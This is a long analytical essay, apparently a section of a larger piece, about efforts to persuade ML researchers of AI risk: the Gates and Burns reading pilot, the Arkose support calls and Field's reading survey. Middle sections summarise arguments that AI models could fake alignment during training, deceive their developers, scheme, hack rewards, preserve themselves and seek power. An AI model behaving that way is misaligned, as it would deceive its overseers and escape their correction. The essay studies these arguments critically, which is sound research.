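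The second suggestion alarmed a third reader, who objected that choosing arguments by how well audiences receive them works equally well for true and false arguments. The reply was that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that people whose attention is drawn to a topic can still reject the conclusion. Explaining a true claim in the terms an audience finds easiest is reasonable, but an organiser who picks texts by approval alone will eventually drop the parts of the argument that people dislike, including any that are correct.

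Some people used the ranking to decide which texts to recommend. One reader said the Steinhardt and Gates pieces would be the default recommendation from then on. Gates often recommended Bowman's article first. These may well be good choices, but the pilot is evidence only that researchers won't mind receiving them.

### The larger study and Arkose

The original plan was much longer and covered more readings. After the pilot, Gates saw a good chance of further testing, depending on funding and on finding a design worth funding. Readers suggested several ideas, such as asking people who do outreach to predict the ranking beforehand, or setting up a standing panel of ML researchers who would take paid surveys and criticise safety arguments. No larger version seems to have appeared.

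Gates instead began supplying the kind of material that the pilot's readers had seemed to want. Gates and Burns had called for more short technical primers, collections of problems that ML researchers could start on immediately, and published papers to forward to them. *Resources I send to AI researchers about AI safety* (Gates, 2023) listed readings that had grown out of the interview emails. Gates later retired the list in favour of the resource pages of Arkose, Gates's nonprofit.

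Arkose mainly held individual calls with professors, doctoral students and people in industry who had ML experience but were fairly new to AI safety. According to Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*, it had a staff of three and funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. After a call of 30 to 45 minutes, it could recommend safety papers in the person's own research area, along with grants, jobs and possible collaborators. Readers could filter its public list of papers by topic, which suits researchers who want to see work near their own before reading anything general. Arkose also asked people with ML expertise to review its materials, either for free or for pay.

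Gates later handed the organisation over to Victoria Brook and moved to FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, but stayed on as Arkose's president in an advisory role. By then Arkose had held 161 calls and had responses from 86 participants about how the call would change their involvement in AI safety. About 79 percent felt that it had accelerated their efforts, most of them by three months or less. Only three of the 86 reported a significant change of direction.

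Brook's team closed Arkose in 2025 for lack of funding. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it had spoken with 311 professionals, nearly all of them only once. Arkose reported that 78 percent of those who gave feedback said the first call had accelerated their involvement, but only 52 percent gave feedback, so this was about 41 percent of everyone it spoke with. They answered immediately after a friendly conversation, and Gates's interviews had already shown that researchers who expressed interest did not necessarily act on it. Arkose asked participants again after six months and published a chart of their answers, but it kept individual career changes and research private, so outsiders cannot check what the calls led to.

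Most of Arkose's participants came from the same pool as the pilot's. Arkose arranged 179 of its calls by emailing researchers with papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, filtered for those most likely to benefit. It wrote to between 200 and 500 ML professionals a week, and 2.3 percent responded, or roughly 5 to 12 people. The team had applied to every major funder of this kind of work and was refused with little or no explanation. It guessed that funders feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. The paper list and other resources were to stay online, with fewer updates.

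## What the eight texts argued and what readers objected to

The Steinhardt series that ranked first in the pilot by Gates and Burns defends philosophical thought experiments, and the Bowman text that ranked third warns of AI systems that deceive people and seek power. It therefore seems too simple to say that the researchers liked technical texts and avoided ones about catastrophe, as the ranking alone might suggest.

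### Steinhardt, Gates and Bowman

Steinhardt contrasts two ways of thinking about the dangers of future ML systems. People who take what he calls the Engineering approach extrapolate from empirical trends, while those who take the Philosophy approach reason about much more advanced systems, often through thought experiments. He guessed that the median ML researcher had roughly zero sympathy for Philosophy.

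In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), the first post after the introduction, he uses the engineers' own method to argue against them. He uses "emergence" for a qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase, as when enough uranium in one place starts a chain reaction. His examples from AI include "grokking" and GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do. In a 2021 experiment on grokking, neural networks memorised small logic and mathematics problems within 1,000 training steps but failed on new ones. After about 100,000 steps they began to solve new problems, and by a million steps they solved nearly all of them.

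Steinhardt dates four such breaks to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He argues that anyone who trusts trends should extrapolate this one too and expect more surprises. He concedes in a footnote that his list probably suffers from selection bias. When a reader accused him of ranking philosophy above engineering without evidence, he replied that people in ML usually rely on about 95 percent empiricism and 5 percent philosophy. He said he would prefer a split closer to half and half, and put himself at 70–30.

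The third post, *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022), is about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards. Steinhardt assumes that the model perfectly maximises its own reward, that this reward differs from the one its designers use to train it, and that the model values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

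Suppose a model's goal gives it 1 point each time it takes a certain action and 0 points when it takes the action its designers want. It goes through 1,000 training steps and is then used a million times after release. If it takes the 1-point action from the start, it collects a few points before training changes how it acts. If it does what the designers want for all 1,000 steps, they see perfect behaviour until release, training leaves it roughly unchanged, and it can then collect up to a million points.

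Steinhardt wrote that he had first found this argument "pretty crazy and implausible", because current systems were bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own training. Emergence made him trust that reaction less, since both abilities could appear without anyone designing them. But he also gives four reasons for doubt:

- It isn't clear why a model would come to maximise a reward at all.
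- A model would probably learn what its designers want before it became able to make long-term plans.
- Most agents, humans included, don't maximise any simple reward.
- Complex stories about the future are almost always wrong.

He ends up expecting something similar, but with many details different. He lists research he wants to see as a result, such as supervising how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves.

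Steinhardt's third post is entirely about an alignment failure, although one commenter on the pilot thought he barely mentioned alignment. He does not discuss human extinction. The closest he comes is a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, where a pile of uranium 56 layers high did nothing and an unsupervised pile of 57 layers would have killed everyone nearby. Enrico Fermi, who built it, knew where the threshold lay and had cadmium rods to slow the reaction. Steinhardt writes that AI researchers have no theory to predict such thresholds and no equivalent of the rods.

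Gates argued more directly, before turning to the interviews, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would pose an existential risk if it were not aligned. Gates was an outsider to ML, with a doctorate in neuroscience and a specialism in computational models of thought, according to the Stanford profile *Vael Gates*.

Bowman wrote his essay, hosted on a New York University site, for other NLP researchers. He begins with claims they could check. Models had reached human scores on most of the benchmarks the field had considered credible in 2018 or 2019. Academics still made strong negative claims about language models that ten minutes of using a recent model would refute. The field was also solving hard problems by accident, since GPT-3 could reason step by step even though nobody had designed it to.

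He then argues that another decade or so at this pace could plausibly bring human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning. A government could then afford the equivalent of one censor or intelligence agent for each citizen. People would also set up AI systems to write plans, carry them out and revise them. Bowman thinks that if such a system's goals did not closely match human values, it would probably seek power and deceive people, for the same instrumental reasons that Gates had given interviewees. His toy example is a system that maximises a product's profits, which it could increase by coercing customers and overpowering regulators.

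Bowman also gives an example closer to daily practice, in which developers train a model on human feedback to be truthful and seem to succeed. A model with little understanding of its situation would probably try to tell the truth, but one that understood its situation well might say whatever its developers believe, even when they are wrong. He admits that models did not yet have this kind of awareness, which is partly reassuring but also makes the problem hard to study experimentally.

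Two other features of the essay probably helped it with this audience. Bowman partly distanced himself from the groups that researchers associate with AI risk. In one section he asked whether he was really talking about effective altruism, "Those Weird Rationalists" or colonising Mars, and answered a little for the first and no for the rest. He also told readers what they could do, saying that many open problems in alignment look like NLP research and naming a funder and laboratories that were hiring.

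### Schulman and Russell

*Frequent arguments about alignment* (Schulman, 2021) is a dialogue between a Skeptic and an Advocate, based on conversations with ML people who did not specialise in safety. Schulman mostly sides with the Advocate. The Skeptic first suggests that alignment will solve itself, because a smarter model will know what humans value and developers will only need to prompt it properly. The Advocate answers that a model trained to imitate internet text will repeat common mistakes even when it has learned that they are mistakes, and that smarter models will find cleverer ways to earn reward without doing the job.

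The Skeptic then doubts that alignment is a separate subject, because getting a model to do what people want is also how a company makes a good product. The Advocate accepts the overlap but replies that solving the hardest problems, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, is rarely the quickest way to improve a product. Finally, the Skeptic proposes waiting until models are powerful enough to show the problems. The Advocate replies that researchers can do useful work on existing models and that a major conceptual advance may take longer than the time available.

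Schulman wrote a dialogue between a Skeptic and an Advocate, and asked readers for stronger arguments on the Skeptic's side. One commenter responded by pointing out that "misalignment" once meant AI systems with large-scale goals that would lead them to harm everyone, but had come to mean AI systems that don't do quite what people want. Evidence for the second kind is easy to find, but does not by itself support a fear of the first. The commenter added that language models might even count against that fear, because they seemed fairly intelligent without having much of a goal. Another reader noticed that the Advocate's answers were three to six times as long as the Skeptic's questions.

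Russell wrote for the general readers of *Edge*, an online magazine, in response to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). In that piece, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared fear of AI to religion. He asked readers to imagine cheap drones that kill people, sent out in one case by teenagers or terrorists and in another by an AI system. He argued that society should control the drones, since they cause the harm either way, and dismissed the worry about an AI system running them as speculative.

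Russell's title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called the idea of power from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell used the story to show that an expert's denial may be worth little, but conceded that it proves nothing about AI. He argues that designers may give a system a goal that does not perfectly match human values, and that a sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* sets out this argument, and Gates later put the same two points to interviewees. In the passage that FHI (Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute) reproduced, Russell says the concern is the quality of a machine's decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness".

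Russell supports the first part with something ML researchers know from their own work. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. A delivery system set to minimise only travel time will burn any amount of fuel to save one second. If people forget to include something they care about in the objective, the system may sacrifice it in the same way.

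### Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith

Christiano's talk gives an overview of alignment research. He defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operators want, though it can still misunderstand them or make mistakes. He then divides alignment into smaller problems. One is reducing the "alignment tax", the disadvantage of using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, because competing companies are more likely to accept the tax if it is low. He also separates choosing a good training objective from making sure that the trained system adopts that objective in unfamiliar situations.

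The map in Christiano's talk is useful to someone who has already decided to work on alignment. He was speaking to effective altruists and spent little time persuading doubters, which may be why the talk did only moderately well with researchers who weren't planning to work on alignment.

Cotra, in contrast, wrote an introduction for general readers and built it on one analogy. An eight-year-old has inherited a company worth a trillion dollars and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where to live and which school to attend. As Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells it, the child can use only a work trial or an interview, without résumés or references. The fortune attracts a crowd of applicants, who fall into three types:

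- "Saints" genuinely want to help the child.
- "Sycophants" want to please the child in the short run, even when this does lasting harm.
- "Schemers" want the money and power for themselves.

The child might ask the applicants to explain their plans and hire whoever sounds best, but that rewards being able to convince an eight-year-old. Sycophants and schemers can be as convincing as saints, and perhaps more so. In the analogy, the child represents the people who train a very capable model, the trial represents the training, and the applicants represent the different models that training might produce. The introduction to the interview *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* also applies the analogy to training very general, very capable models with current deep learning methods.

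Cotra said the analogy was imperfect and meant only to convey an intuition. An ML researcher could object that applicants arrive with motives already formed, whereas training forms a model's motives. Developers can also test a model millions of times and examine its internals, though not yet very well. Cotra could reply that none of this helps if the judges can't tell good answers from merely pleasing ones. Elsewhere in the essay she worries that models will one day decide "what sort of galaxy-scale civilization to aim for", a phrase that could put off a reader who had followed her argument until then.

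Carlsmith's talk draws on his long report of 2021, in which he splits the case for existential risk into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand how to gain power in the real world (65 percent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems (80 percent).
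3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, over a trillion dollars' worth (65 percent).
5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

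Multiplied together, the six numbers give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10 percent. A reader who halves the third and fifth numbers still gets a little over 1 percent. A researcher could therefore dispute a good deal of the argument and be left with a risk that no engineer would accept in a bridge.

The format makes it easy for readers to see where they disagree with Carlsmith. It is also difficult for readers new to the subject, because the first premise contains several definitions and the probabilities are, as Carlsmith says explicitly, his own judgements and not based on data. Researchers who expect numbers to come from measurements may consider these worse than no numbers at all.

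### What the researchers complained about

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns listed the criticisms that recurred in the written answers. Researchers wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk, and an emphasis on fears. They wanted authors to be "realistic", not "speculative", and to provide empirical evidence.

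The list of complaints gives no counts and does not link complaints to particular texts, so they can only be matched by looking at what the texts contain. The wish to hear from AI researchers fits Cotra and Carlsmith best. The dislike of philosophy fits Carlsmith, though Steinhardt's third post is philosophical too. A complaint about speculation could apply to any of the eight. Even Steinhardt's series drew this complaint on the forum where he posted it. One reader there called deceptive alignment one of the "sci-fi scenario discussions" and objected that the argument had no connection to real systems.

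Some of these complaints object to an argument, and others only express distaste. Carlsmith's six premises could all be true even though he is a philosopher. His background is still a fair reason for a busy person to stop watching, because someone who can't check a forecast about ML has to judge it partly by the forecaster's knowledge of ML. Disliking an emphasis on fear isn't an argument unless the researcher adds a reason, for example that frightened people choose bad research projects or bad laws.

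"Speculative" can be an insult or shorthand for a serious objection. Steinhardt made one such objection when he remarked that complex stories are almost always wrong. If a story has six steps and each has an 80 percent chance of coming true given the previous ones, the whole story has about a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶). Most people overestimate such stories because every step sounds likely. Carlsmith had already allowed for this by multiplying his probabilities. A critic who raises this objection against him has to say which probability is too high, and also consider that a catastrophe might happen in a way he did not list.

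Lanier argued a different version, that worrying about AI drew attention away from dangerous devices that people could control. Russell's essay offers a partial answer, since a system able to acquire resources would not be limited to the devices its owners had given it, but Lanier doubted that systems would have that ability.

The demand for empirical evidence is the strongest complaint, and two of the better-liked authors partly conceded it. Bowman admitted that models did not yet have the awareness that deception requires. Schulman's Skeptic wanted to wait for models that show the problem, and the Advocate agreed that progress would be faster with them. Researchers who ask for evidence may also mean that they have nothing to work on without it, since they need a model to test, a task and a measure of success. Bowman, unlike Carlsmith, offered problems of this kind.

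The written answers run to about 60 pages. One reader who skimmed them thought that many of the researchers already knew the basic safety ideas and did not accept them, for reasons they had not fully explained. The reader wanted Gates and Burns to study those reasons, and found it suspicious that effective altruists gave so little intellectual credit to ML researchers outside their movement. Gates pointed to the second half of the talk, on the interviews, and found the disagreement unsurprising because effective altruists and AI researchers have different goals. Different goals explain why two people work on different things, but not why they assign different probabilities to the same event, so the reader's question remains open.

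In 2022 the researchers complained about the lack of evidence, and that complaint is now somewhat weaker. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) treats reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) and harmful behaviour by AI agents as problems that developers can detect and measure in existing models. Researchers can now run experiments on failures that Schulman and Bowman could only predict. However, the essay also describes the alignment of current models favourably and says the main difficulty lies in failures that developers will not easily detect, which include Cotra's schemers. Someone who found her essay speculative in 2022 could now accept all the findings about misbehaving agents and still reject the inference from those agents to a model that successfully hides its aims.

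### Style, standing and content

The next table sets out the features that might explain the ranking. "Position" is the item's place in the reading order.

| Overall rank | Item | Author's field | Intended audience | Directness about existential risk | Format | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt | Machine learning | ML researchers | Low; deceptive models but not extinction | Blog series | 3 |
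| 2 | Gates | Computational cognitive science | Academics, including AI researchers | High | Talk | 7 |
| 3 | Bowman | NLP | NLP researchers | High | Essay | 2 |
| 4 | Schulman | Machine learning | People who work on alignment | Low; a few sentences | Dialogue | 8 |
| 5 | Russell | Computer science | General readers | High, but short | Essay | 1 |
| 6 | Christiano | Alignment research | Effective altruists | Medium; largely taken for granted | Talk | 6 |
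| 7 | Cotra | Analysis for a grantmaker | General readers | High | Essay | 5 |
| 8 | Carlsmith | Philosophy | Effective altruists | Very high; the whole subject | Talk | 4 |

The top three fit the conclusion that researchers preferred texts written for an ML audience. Schulman and Russell fit it less well, because Schulman wanted to prepare alignment workers for objections they would face, and Russell was writing for the public. Perhaps researchers liked Schulman's text because he took his Skeptic's lines from people like them.

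Eight texts are too few to separate these explanations statistically. Suppose a model includes an overall average (one number), whether the author is a technical researcher (one), three kinds of audience (two), three levels of directness (two), talk or text (one) and position in the order (one). It would have to estimate eight numbers from eight average scores, so it could fit practically any set of scores perfectly, including random ones. A perfect fit would therefore not be evidence for any of the explanations.

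Comparing pairs of texts does not show why researchers agreed with one more than the other. Bowman and Carlsmith both argue that capable systems with the wrong goals would seek power, and the researchers agreed more with Bowman. But Bowman is also an NLP researcher who addressed the readers as colleagues and offered them jobs and research problems. His text could be skimmed, came second in the order, and put no probability on the disempowerment of humanity. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

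Good evidence from outside AI safety supports the explanation from standing. Huber, Inoua, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate had written together. Reviewers saw only the laureate's name, only the associate's, or no name. Rejection was recommended by 23 percent of those who saw the laureate's name, 48 percent of those who saw no name, and 65 percent of those who saw the associate's. The text was identical, so showing the associate's name instead of the laureate's was enough to raise the rejection rate by 42 percentage points.

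That is a very large effect, and Cotra and Carlsmith would likely have scored somewhat better under Steinhardt's name. But it doesn't show that the authors' standing produced the ranking. Few pairs of authors differ as much as a Nobel laureate and a novice, and Huber and colleagues asked whether a paper deserved publication, not whether its conclusion was true. Standing also predicts the order of the eight badly. Russell, who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook, came fifth, behind Gates, who had no standing in ML. Christiano came sixth, although he had led the alignment team at OpenAI. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls him the most respected alignment researcher in most circles, but those circles probably included few of the people who rated him.

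### Disliking the presentation or rejecting the claim

Outreach workers would like to know whether researchers disliked how Cotra and Carlsmith presented the case or rejected the case itself, because a better-written text could win them over only if the presentation was the problem.

Bowman's essay is the best evidence in the pilot that presentation matters, because readers received it well even though it mentions catastrophe in its first paragraph and later explains why AI systems might deceive their owners. Gates's talk is weaker evidence, since the participants knew Gates. The two items show at least that researchers will tolerate the subject of existential risk. Readers may have agreed with Bowman mainly about the pace of progress in NLP, which takes up much of the essay, and passed over the rest.

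Later events give some further support to the idea that presentation mattered. A reader asked Gates how *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, an essay written for ML people, would have done. Gates was especially interested in it but thought it had come out slightly too late to include. Gates expected much less of a longer piece by Cotra that resembled Carlsmith's in argument and manner. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) later published a version of the essay at ICLR, one of the three conferences from which Gates and Burns had drawn their readers. It argues that AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively, develop misaligned goals and pursue them by seeking power. Cotra and Carlsmith make similar claims, but this version refers to experiments and is written as a conference paper.

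Reviewers who accept a position paper judge that it deserves discussion, even if they disagree with it. The acceptance shows that the ML profession does not dismiss the argument when someone presents it in the usual way, but not how many ML researchers believe it.

However, the researchers' agreement scores were lowest for Cotra and Carlsmith, and agreement should depend less on style than any other question. Many of Gates's interviewees had also rejected the alignment argument after hearing it from a friendly person who answered their questions, so poor presentation is unlikely to be the reason. Most plausibly, both explanations are partly right. Presentation determined how far researchers would go along with an author, and many stopped at the claim that companies would release a dangerous system without noticing.

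An experiment could settle more of this. The organisers would rewrite Carlsmith's argument in a technical style, prepare a version of each text without the claim about existential risk, and show the author's name to half of the readers. Varying style, content and name in this way makes eight versions. If each reader gets one at random, the organisers can test each feature by comparing one half of the readers with the other. With *N* readers and the pilot's spread of about 1.1 points, the standard error of each comparison is 2.2/√*N*, so about 150 readers would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a point. If one in 20 conference authors accepted, the organisers would have to invite around 3,000. They would need still more readers to find out whether a famous name helps a philosophical text more than a technical one.

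### Arguments that persuade and arguments that are true

Commenters on the pilot disagreed about whether anyone should want to know which version of a text is most persuasive. One anonymous commenter concluded from the pilot that pushing the texts that committed people find most natural can backfire, and that winning allies requires attention to their goals and tastes. The commenter said this goes against the norms of the Rationalist community, where people expect an argument to succeed on its merits.

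The sharpest exchange was over the suggestion that an uncontroversial text might do more in the long run. The commenter who suggested this had compared the method to a propaganda technique, which frightened a second commenter. The second commenter wrote that if the strength of such arguments did not depend on their being true, people worried about AI should "burn them with fire". The first commenter deleted the mention of propaganda but defended the method as fair, because someone who thought that AI posed no existential risk would be welcome to use it too, by opening with the points that made most sense to a worried person. The first commenter expected the truest arguments to win if everybody did this.

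The test works well for a conversation between two people with equal time, but less well for a campaign. If one side has more money, more staff and better data on what audiences like, it will win more converts with the same method, whether or not that side is right. In this case, funders concerned about AI risk were paying for outreach to researchers, and nobody was running a comparable programme to persuade worried people that they were wrong.

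One commenter was open to gentler introductions but warned that they might lead people to work on topics that matter less for existential safety. A researcher who has read only Steinhardt's first post could reasonably decide to study emergence and never get to the problem the outreach worker had in mind.

Still, the pilot gives little reason to think that researchers like a text less when it admits weaknesses. Steinhardt gave four reasons to doubt his own scenario and came first. Gates spent much of the talk on researchers' objections, Schulman included a speaker for the opposing side, and both finished in the top half. Carlsmith was at least as candid, with an estimate that left a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe, but came last, so candour did not guarantee a good reception.

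## A randomised reading test with 111 AI experts

Gates and Burns did not ask their raters how worried they were about AI before or after the reading, so the pilot could not show whether any text had changed anyone's mind. Severin Field tested this in a survey he ran during a summer AI fellowship in Cambridge. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short excerpts and asked them to rate the same nine statements before and after reading it.

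Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors but also about 100 doctoral students, and 111 people took part, or about 10 percent. The response rate among those he emailed was probably a little lower, but Field could not calculate it exactly because some participants seem to have heard about the survey in other ways. Participants needed a master's-level understanding of ML or at least a year in a relevant job. Some were AI safety researchers, and the rest worked in universities, in industry or elsewhere.

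Field mentions no payment in the paper or its consent form. In the form, Field asked participants for under ten minutes to answer questions and under five minutes to read. Field also told them at the start that the survey would assess their familiarity with AI safety concepts, a subject Gates had left out of the interview invitation. Anyone who found the subject silly could therefore decline at that point without losing anything.

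### The four excerpts

One group read part of Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which was also used in the pilot. The essay is about capable systems that pursue a slightly wrong goal and protect themselves to reach it.

A second group read from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Bill Joy published in WIRED magazine in April 2000, when he was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Only large governments could build nuclear weapons, because they were complex and needed expensive materials that were hard to get. Joy thought the new technologies would lack this protection, and gave the example of a mad scientist in a novel who creates a virus that could wipe out humanity. He also feared that computers would become more intelligent than people, or that a small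 group would control the robots and decide everyone else's future. He wanted scientists to take personal responsibility, as some who built the atomic bomb had done, and to give up the most dangerous research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He measures AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the best models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and more efficient algorithms add about another half. Together they give a factor of ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. He also counts the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks.

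Leopold Aschenbrenner says that models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-school student's in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expects another jump of that size by 2027 and calls AGI by then "strikingly plausible". He says hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research. Axios listed "Trust the trendlines" first among its ten takeaways in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

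The control group read a more recent WIRED article, *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI* (Knight, 2024). It appeared on 2 August 2024, so Field must have collected the responses after that date. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published a statement on extinction risk in 2023, lists the article on its website, which is another reason to think the article was a weak control.

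### The nine statements

Field drew the statements from common objections in Gates's interview transcripts, using a language model to help find them. Those interviews predate ChatGPT, so the list omits any objection that became common only later.

Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field classed some statements as "AI as a tool" beliefs and others as "AI as an agent" beliefs. The last column shows the share of the whole sample that agreed, where Field reports it.

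| | Statement | Field's class | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | | |
| 2 | Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | | 57% |
| 3 | Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | | |
| 4 | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Tool | |
| 5 | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Tool | |
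| 6 | We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | Tool | |
| 7 | Self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | Agent | 51% |
| 8 | Safety work slows progress and wastes time | | 17% |
| 9 | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% |

The excerpts are relevant to different statements. Aschenbrenner's argument mainly concerns statements 1 and 3, about how soon AGI will come and whether current methods can produce it. Russell's concerns statements 4, 6 and 7. Joy wrote long before today's ML methods, and much of his essay is about viruses and nanotechnology, so a reader could accept all of it without changing many of their answers. An excerpt could therefore persuade its readers and still change the average answer to only one or two of the nine statements.

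### A slight shift towards concern

After the reading, participants agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, but neither change was statistically significant. Responses were also similar across excerpts, even between readers of Aschenbrenner and readers of the control article.

Field published the changes only in charts, without a table of averages or margins of error. The chart of changes covers statements 1, 5 and 9, and he notes that the other questions gave the same result. It omits the three statements that Russell's excerpt was most likely to affect. Readers can see that the changes were small, but they can't calculate the largest effect consistent with the data.

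Agreement with statement 9 also had limited room to rise, since 77 percent of the experts agreed with it, and someone who already agreed could move only from 4 to 5. The statement also doesn't specify a kind of catastrophe. When Field asked about misconceptions, one participant wrote that the pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, and another pointed to slow damage such as fake news and inequality. Both could agree with statement 9 while rejecting everything Russell says about machines with the wrong goals.

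Researchers who agree with a statement about catastrophe might never have raised the subject themselves. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers gave a very different picture from the headlines about existential threats. The 77 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many AI experts worry about losing control of AI, although Field could still use the statement to look for changes in agreement.

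### The best-liked excerpt and the scornful comments

Participants also rated how "plausible and convincing" they found the arguments and evidence in their excerpt, and Russell's excerpt scored highest. Field concluded that views backed by experts were generally better received than alarmist scenarios or media pieces, but he found no statistically significant differences in reactions to the excerpts, so Russell's lead may be due to chance. The same essay came only fifth of eight in the pilot, where it faced stronger competition than in Field's survey, including texts by Steinhardt and Bowman.

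Even if Russell's lead is real, his readers did not change their answers noticeably more than the other readers did. They may have found his argument convincing because they already accepted it.

Field asked participants what they found most implausible or problematic about the reading, and published four of the answers. He doesn't say which excerpt each answer is about, but two clearly fit Aschenbrenner. One participant compared the talk of orders of magnitude to the "bullshit thinking" of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who, according to the participant, had expected human-level intelligence once a chip held as many transistors as a brain has neurons. The other wrote that nobody with "a scientific brain" would extrapolate from a graph like this. By the same logic, this participant said, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would eventually give us transistors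 smaller than the Planck length, a physical limit far smaller than an atom.

The participant's point about Moore's law is true but proves less than they thought. If the number of transistors in a given area doubles every two years, their width halves every four. Starting from today's tens of nanometres, transistors would reach the Planck length after about 90 halvings, or some 360 years. The trend has to end long before that, but it held for decades. Someone who used it in 1985 to forecast three years ahead, about as far as Aschenbrenner was extrapolating, would have done well.

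The comparison with Kurzweil is the better objection. Aschenbrenner can measure computing power, but "smart high-schooler" is not a unit of measurement, and a steady trend in computing is not enough to predict what AI will be able to do after the next 10,000-fold increase. He replies that sceptics have repeatedly named things deep learning would never do and have quickly been wrong. That is a good reason to expect further progress, but a weaker reason to expect it to reach human level in a particular year.

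Another participant saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Readers in the pilot had similarly complained about speculation. Field selected these comments, so they don't show how many readers shared these objections.

### What 87 readers could show

Field took the lack of change across such different excerpts as a sign that experts hold robust, coherent worldviews. He suggested that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs. This may be true, but his survey was too small to support it.

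Suppose *n* people read each of two excerpts, and the true difference between the groups is *d* standard deviations. For the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, *d* must be at least

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

A difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. The observed difference varies by chance around the true one, so the formula adds a margin of 0.84, which makes the observed difference significant four times out of five. Only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each excerpt. With *n* = 22 the formula gives about 0.84, and a small correction for estimating the spread from so few people raises it to roughly 0.85.

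On a five-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, that is a full point. Comparing how much each reader's answers changed makes the test more sensitive. If answers before and after the reading correlate at 0.8, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 0.65 points. To produce a difference that large, about two in three readers of an excerpt would have to move a whole point further than readers of the control article, after less than five minutes of reading.

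The next table applies the same method to the three effect sizes that psychologists conventionally call small, moderate and large. The last column assumes that 8 percent of the people invited finish the reading, as in Field's survey (87 of 1,090), and that a study again has four excerpts.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Chance that 22 readers per excerpt detect it | Readers per excerpt for an 80% chance | Invitations needed |
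|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | about 390 | about 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 37% | about 64 | about 3,200 |
| 0.8 | 74% | about 26 | about 1,300 |

If one excerpt had a moderate effect compared with the control article, Field would probably have missed it. He therefore cannot rule out moderate differences between the excerpts, and he has almost no evidence about small ones. To find a small effect, he would have had to write to about 20,000 researchers. AI Impacts invited about that many to a survey on the future of AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

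The survey is more informative about whether the readers as a group changed their views. Field can pool all 87 changes to test this, and assuming the same correlation of 0.8, he would probably have detected an average shift of about a quarter of a point. A large general move towards concern is therefore unlikely. But the pooled test includes the control readers, which leaves no comparison group, so even a significant shift could have come from answering the same questions twice.

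### The 24 who left and the five minutes

Of the 111 participants, 24 (22 percent) did not continue past the reading. Some may have run out of time, but if sceptics were more likely to leave, those who stayed would be more concerned on average than the original group.

AI Impacts, in its *FAQ* on how it surveys researchers, estimated how much dropout could have skewed its own results. Of the people who answered at least one question in its 2023 survey, 95 percent reached the end. Even if the missing 5 percent were the least concerned, the true median would be at the 47.5th percentile of those who finished, which is a very small shift. In Field's survey, the same worst case puts the true median at about the 37th percentile. AI Impacts did not ask people to stop and read an essay, so its survey was probably easier to finish.

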